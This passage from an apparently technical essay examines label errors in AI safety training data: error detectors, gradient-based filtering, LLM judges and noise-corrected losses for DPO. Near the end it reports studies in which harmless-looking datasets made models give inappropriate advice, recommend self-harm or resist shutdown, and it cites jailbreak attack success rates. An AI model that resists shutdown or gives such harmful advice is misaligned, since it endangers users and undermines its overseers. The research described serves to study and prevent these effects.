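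Nearest neighbours, the method behind Zhu and colleagues' audit, was best at finding label errors, but on both datasets the classifiers trained after this cleaning did worse than those trained on uncleaned data. This may be because the method also removed correct examples the classifiers needed. Confident learning was the worst at finding errors in the tweets but led to one of the better classifiers. Across all the datasets, nearest neighbours, CINCER and the area under the margin did not significantly change the classifiers' performance, and Goswami and colleagues conclude that most of these classifiers were fairly robust to label noise.

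A good detection score is therefore weak evidence that cleaning the data will help. The evidence is even weaker for assistants, because neither this benchmark nor the one by Chong and colleagues involved training a model to refuse.

### Influence functions and LLM judges

Influence functions address a different question, namely how much a training example changes a chosen behaviour. For a training example z and a target response, the estimate is

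$$\text{influence}(z) \propto g_{\text{target}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,g_z$$

where each g is the gradient of the loss on that example, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Large language models have too many parameters for H to be practical. Without it, the formula reduces to the inner product of two gradients, the same quantity that predicts how one training step affects another prompt.

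*Follow the Gradient* uses this simpler form to filter Tulu 3, a public set of 939,343 training examples. The method compresses the gradients from the last four blocks of a small Qwen model, which takes about an hour on eight GPUs, and removes the 20% of examples that most resemble a target set of 43,469 unsafe responses from PKU-SafeRLHF. Besides improving the Qwen model as described earlier, this filtering lowered the success rate of attacks that use an optimised string of characters, from 38% to 30% for a Llama model and from 48% to 41% for an Olmo model. When an LLM judge instead removed the 20% of examples it rated least safe, the rates were 39% and 46%.

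This result is fairly strong because each method was tested with three training runs and the models lost little ability. It also updates 2024 work by Luxi He and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples with suspicious gradients raised the success rate of harmful requests to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. When used to filter Tulu 3, their method protected models less well than the new one.

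But the gradient filter does not find wrong labels. Many of the about 188,000 examples it removed were ordinary mathematics and programming tasks. Failed program runs and arithmetic word problems were unusually common among the removed examples, though the paper calls these patterns only suggestive. The gradient score's performance also depends on the model. In a test on insecure code, where chance is 50%, the score ranked a random insecure example above a random secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% for a Qwen model.

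LLM judges are better suited to errors that someone could recognise by reading the example, because they can compare each response with a written policy instead of with the rest of the data. In the earlier experiment by Guan and colleagues, filtering for one safe and one unsafe response greatly reduced harmful compliance, which shows how useful explicit criteria can be. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) raises the possibility that a judge may have seen a public dataset during its own training. Such a judge would probably miss errors more often, because it might repeat the original label from memory.

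### Few errors, many false alarms

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 examples are wrong, and the detector finds 90% of them but also flags 5% of the correct examples. It then flags 90 wrong examples and 495 correct ones, so the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{90}{90+495} \approx 15\%$$

Flagging is still very helpful for human review, because reviewers who check the 585 flagged examples will find 90 errors, compared with about six in a random sample of that size. Deleting the flagged examples automatically is riskier, because it removes more than five correct examples for every wrong one.

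Real detectors are often weaker than the one in this calculation, whose flagged examples are wrong 15 times as often as random ones. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* tested a detector on HH-RLHF pairs and found a ratio of about 1.7. The teacher's filter in the previous section wrongly removed 23% of harmless general instructions, so if 1% of general instructions were harmful, about 96% of what it removed would be harmless.

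A developer can make a detector's flags more accurate by searching where errors are common. If all 100 errors are among 400 harmful prompts and the detector examines only those, it flags 90 wrong examples and 15 correct ones, so 86% of its flags are right. Requiring two detectors to agree would also help if their mistakes were independent, but they probably aren't, because both are likely to flag unusual but correct examples.

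### Errors that look clean and correct examples that look wrong

Confident learning, nearest neighbours, held-out loss and training dynamics all treat the majority pattern as correct, so they fail on topics where most labels are wrong. In the earlier example of a topic with 30 wrong answers and 10 correct refusals, about three-quarters of each example's neighbours on that topic have answers, so the correct refusals look like errors. If the developer lets the algorithm correct the labels it flags, the noise rate on that topic could rise from 75% to 100%.

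Chong and colleagues' results show a milder form of this weakness. Their last TweetNLP test used errors that most crowd workers had agreed on. Held-out loss scored 0.48 on this test, compared with about 0.20 for a random order. Its advantage was much larger on the 5% of labels from dissenting annotators, where it scored 0.68 against about 0.05. Errors from a single teacher that misreads a policy would be even harder to catch, since its labels might contain no disagreement.

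If the data record who wrote each response, a developer can train the detector on all the other annotators' examples before checking one annotator's work. This exposes that annotator's misreading of the policy if others covered the same topic. This comparison isn't possible with a single teacher, but having people check random examples within each topic takes little effort. In the topic with 30 errors among 40 examples, three randomly chosen examples have a 99% chance of including at least one error.

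Conversely, valid borderline examples can look mislabelled because similar prompts have refusals, as with the earlier request to open a filing cabinet legally. Part of the difficulty is that "mislabelled" has no sharp meaning for borderline prompts. George and colleagues call an example mislabelled if the true probability of its label falls below some threshold, and they acknowledge that this definition may not suit cases where rare examples matter most. Borderline prompts are such a case, so a developer who automatically deletes flagged examples could increase over-refusal while reducing the measured noise rate.

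### Harmless examples with harmful effects

Two papers from late 2026 show that even a perfect check of each example would not be enough to make fine-tuning safe. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four models on advice that was appropriate in its own setting. One training set advised researchers to keep and share their data. An LLM judge had already removed the few examples it considered bad, generally under 1%. After training, the models gave inappropriate advice in 11.9% to 31.2% of cases when asked about sensitive data from app users, compared with 0.2% to 2.4% before.

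No label was wrong, so an error detector had nothing to find. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help, but adding 50 correct examples about users' privacy returned the rate to its original level. However, it is hard to know in advance which setting will be affected.

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for datasets that look ordinary but cause behaviours such as recommending self-harm or resisting shutdown in models trained on them. They found 6,575, each with about 150 examples. In a test on 64 of these datasets, 21 machine-learning researchers read examples and guessed which of eight behaviours training would cause. They were right 63% of the time. Random guesses would have been right 50% of the time, because many datasets cause several behaviours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right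 86% of the time, but it named the behaviour the search had targeted only 57% of the time.

The researchers could read many examples from a dataset together, so seeing one example at a time is not a filter's only limit. But Ye and colleagues selected datasets that AI auditors found hard to predict, and ordinary data are probably easier. Many of the effects were also modest, and some did not recur when they trained on the same data again. Neither paper measured refusals of harmful requests, so the evidence for refusal data is indirect. *Follow the Gradient* is more relevant because removing harmless-looking examples made models more resistant to attack. All three papers give developers good reason to test the trained model as well as the data.

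### Correcting the loss

A developer who knows the noise rates can leave the wrong examples in place and change the loss instead. Natarajan and colleagues look for a corrected loss whose average over the noisy labels equals the ordinary loss on the correct label. Let ℓ(R) be the ordinary loss when the label is "refuse" and ℓ(A) the loss when it is "answer". With a and b as before, the corrected losses must satisfy

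$$(1-a)\,\tilde\ell(R) + a\,\tilde\ell(A) = \ell(R), \qquad b\,\tilde\ell(R) + (1-b)\,\tilde\ell(A) = \ell(A)$$

The first equation covers prompts that the model should refuse, and the second covers prompts it should answer. Solving them gives

$$\tilde\ell(R) = \frac{(1-b)\,\ell(R) - a\,\ell(A)}{1-a-b}, \qquad \tilde\ell(A) = \frac{(1-a)\,\ell(A) - b\,\ell(R)}{1-a-b}$$

The earlier dataset with 300 refusals and 100 wrong answers to harmful prompts shows how this works. Here a is 0.25 and b is 0, so the total loss on these prompts, if the model treats them alike, is

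$$300\cdot\frac{\ell(R)-0.25\,\ell(A)}{0.75} + 100\,\ell(A) = 400\,\ell(R)$$

The wrong answers cancel exactly, so the loss is the same as if all 400 prompts had refusals. Ordinary cross-entropy would instead train the model to comply 25% of the time.

The correction is hard to apply to demonstrations because it needs both losses for every prompt, and a prompt with a refusal usually has no written answer. Preference pairs contain both responses. In 2024, Sayak Ray Chowdhury and colleagues used this to derive a corrected form of DPO. If labels are reversed with probability ε, whichever response is better, then a = b = ε and

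$$\tilde{\mathcal L}(y^+,y^-) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal L(y^+,y^-) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal L(y^-,y^+)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

where ℒ(y⁺, y⁻) is the ordinary DPO loss for one pair and ℒ(y⁻, y⁺) is the loss with the responses swapped. Let h be the expression inside the logistic function in the DPO loss, so that σ(h) is the probability the model gives to the labelled order. Differentiating with respect to h shows how strongly each pair pushes the model towards its label:

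$$\text{ordinary: } 1-\sigma(h), \qquad \text{corrected: } 1-\sigma(h) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The correction adds the same constant to every pair's gradient weight. Suppose 10% of labels are reversed and the model already gives the correct order a probability of 0.98. Under ordinary DPO, each correct pair has a weight of 0.02 and each reversed pair has a weight of 0.98. Multiplied by their shares of the data, these become 0.018 and 0.098, so training makes the model worse. The correction adds 0.125 to each pair's weight, which changes the totals to about 0.131 and 0.111. The difference of 0.02 is exactly what ordinary DPO would give if every label were correct.

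Chowdhury and colleagues trained models on film-review sentiment and on HH-RLHF, and found that the corrected loss was more robust to noisy labels than ordinary DPO. The correction assumes that labels are flipped at random, and it does not address the more common problem in HH-RLHF, which is pairs where both responses are safe or both are unsafe.

### Unknown and uneven noise rates

The correction needs the right noise rate. Suppose the true share of wrong answers among harmful prompts is a, the developer assumes â, and b is 0. Substituting â into the corrected loss moves its minimum to

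$$\text{harmful compliance} = \frac{a-\hat a}{1-\hat a}$$

If the true rate is 25% and the developer assumes 10%, the model learns to comply about 17% of the time, which is better than 25% but far from zero. If the developer assumes more than 25%, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the probability of an answer approaches zero, so training pushes the model towards ever more extreme refusal. Since harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes have similar gradients, this could also increase over-refusal. DPO behaves in the same way. With 3% of labels reversed and an assumed rate of 10%, the corrected loss pushes the model ever further towards the response that most labels prefer.

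Knowing the average noise rate is not enough to correct the loss when errors cluster. In the first section's example, the noise rate is 80% for privacy requests and under 7% for other harmful prompts. Even with the correct average of 25%, the corrected loss would lead to about 73% compliance on privacy requests and push refusal too far on the other harmful prompts. Results can be even worse with preference data. In a topic where 75% of pairs are reversed, ordinary DPO settles at a probability of 0.25 for the correct order. Correcting for an assumed noise rate of 10% lowers that probability to about 0.19, because the added constant strengthens the majority, which here is the reversed pairs.

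Estimating the rates from the data requires further assumptions. George and colleagues explain that some methods need examples that almost certainly belong to one class, and others need classes that do not fully overlap. Borderline prompts make both assumptions less plausible. Zhu and colleagues estimate one pair of rates for each dataset but suggest grouping similar texts so that the rates can vary between groups.

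Error-rate estimates are imprecise for small groups of examples. A reviewer who checks 40 examples from a topic and finds four errors can conclude only that the true rate is probably between 3% and 24%. If the true rate is 10%, assuming 3% would leave harmful compliance at about 7%, and assuming 24% would leave the loss with no minimum.
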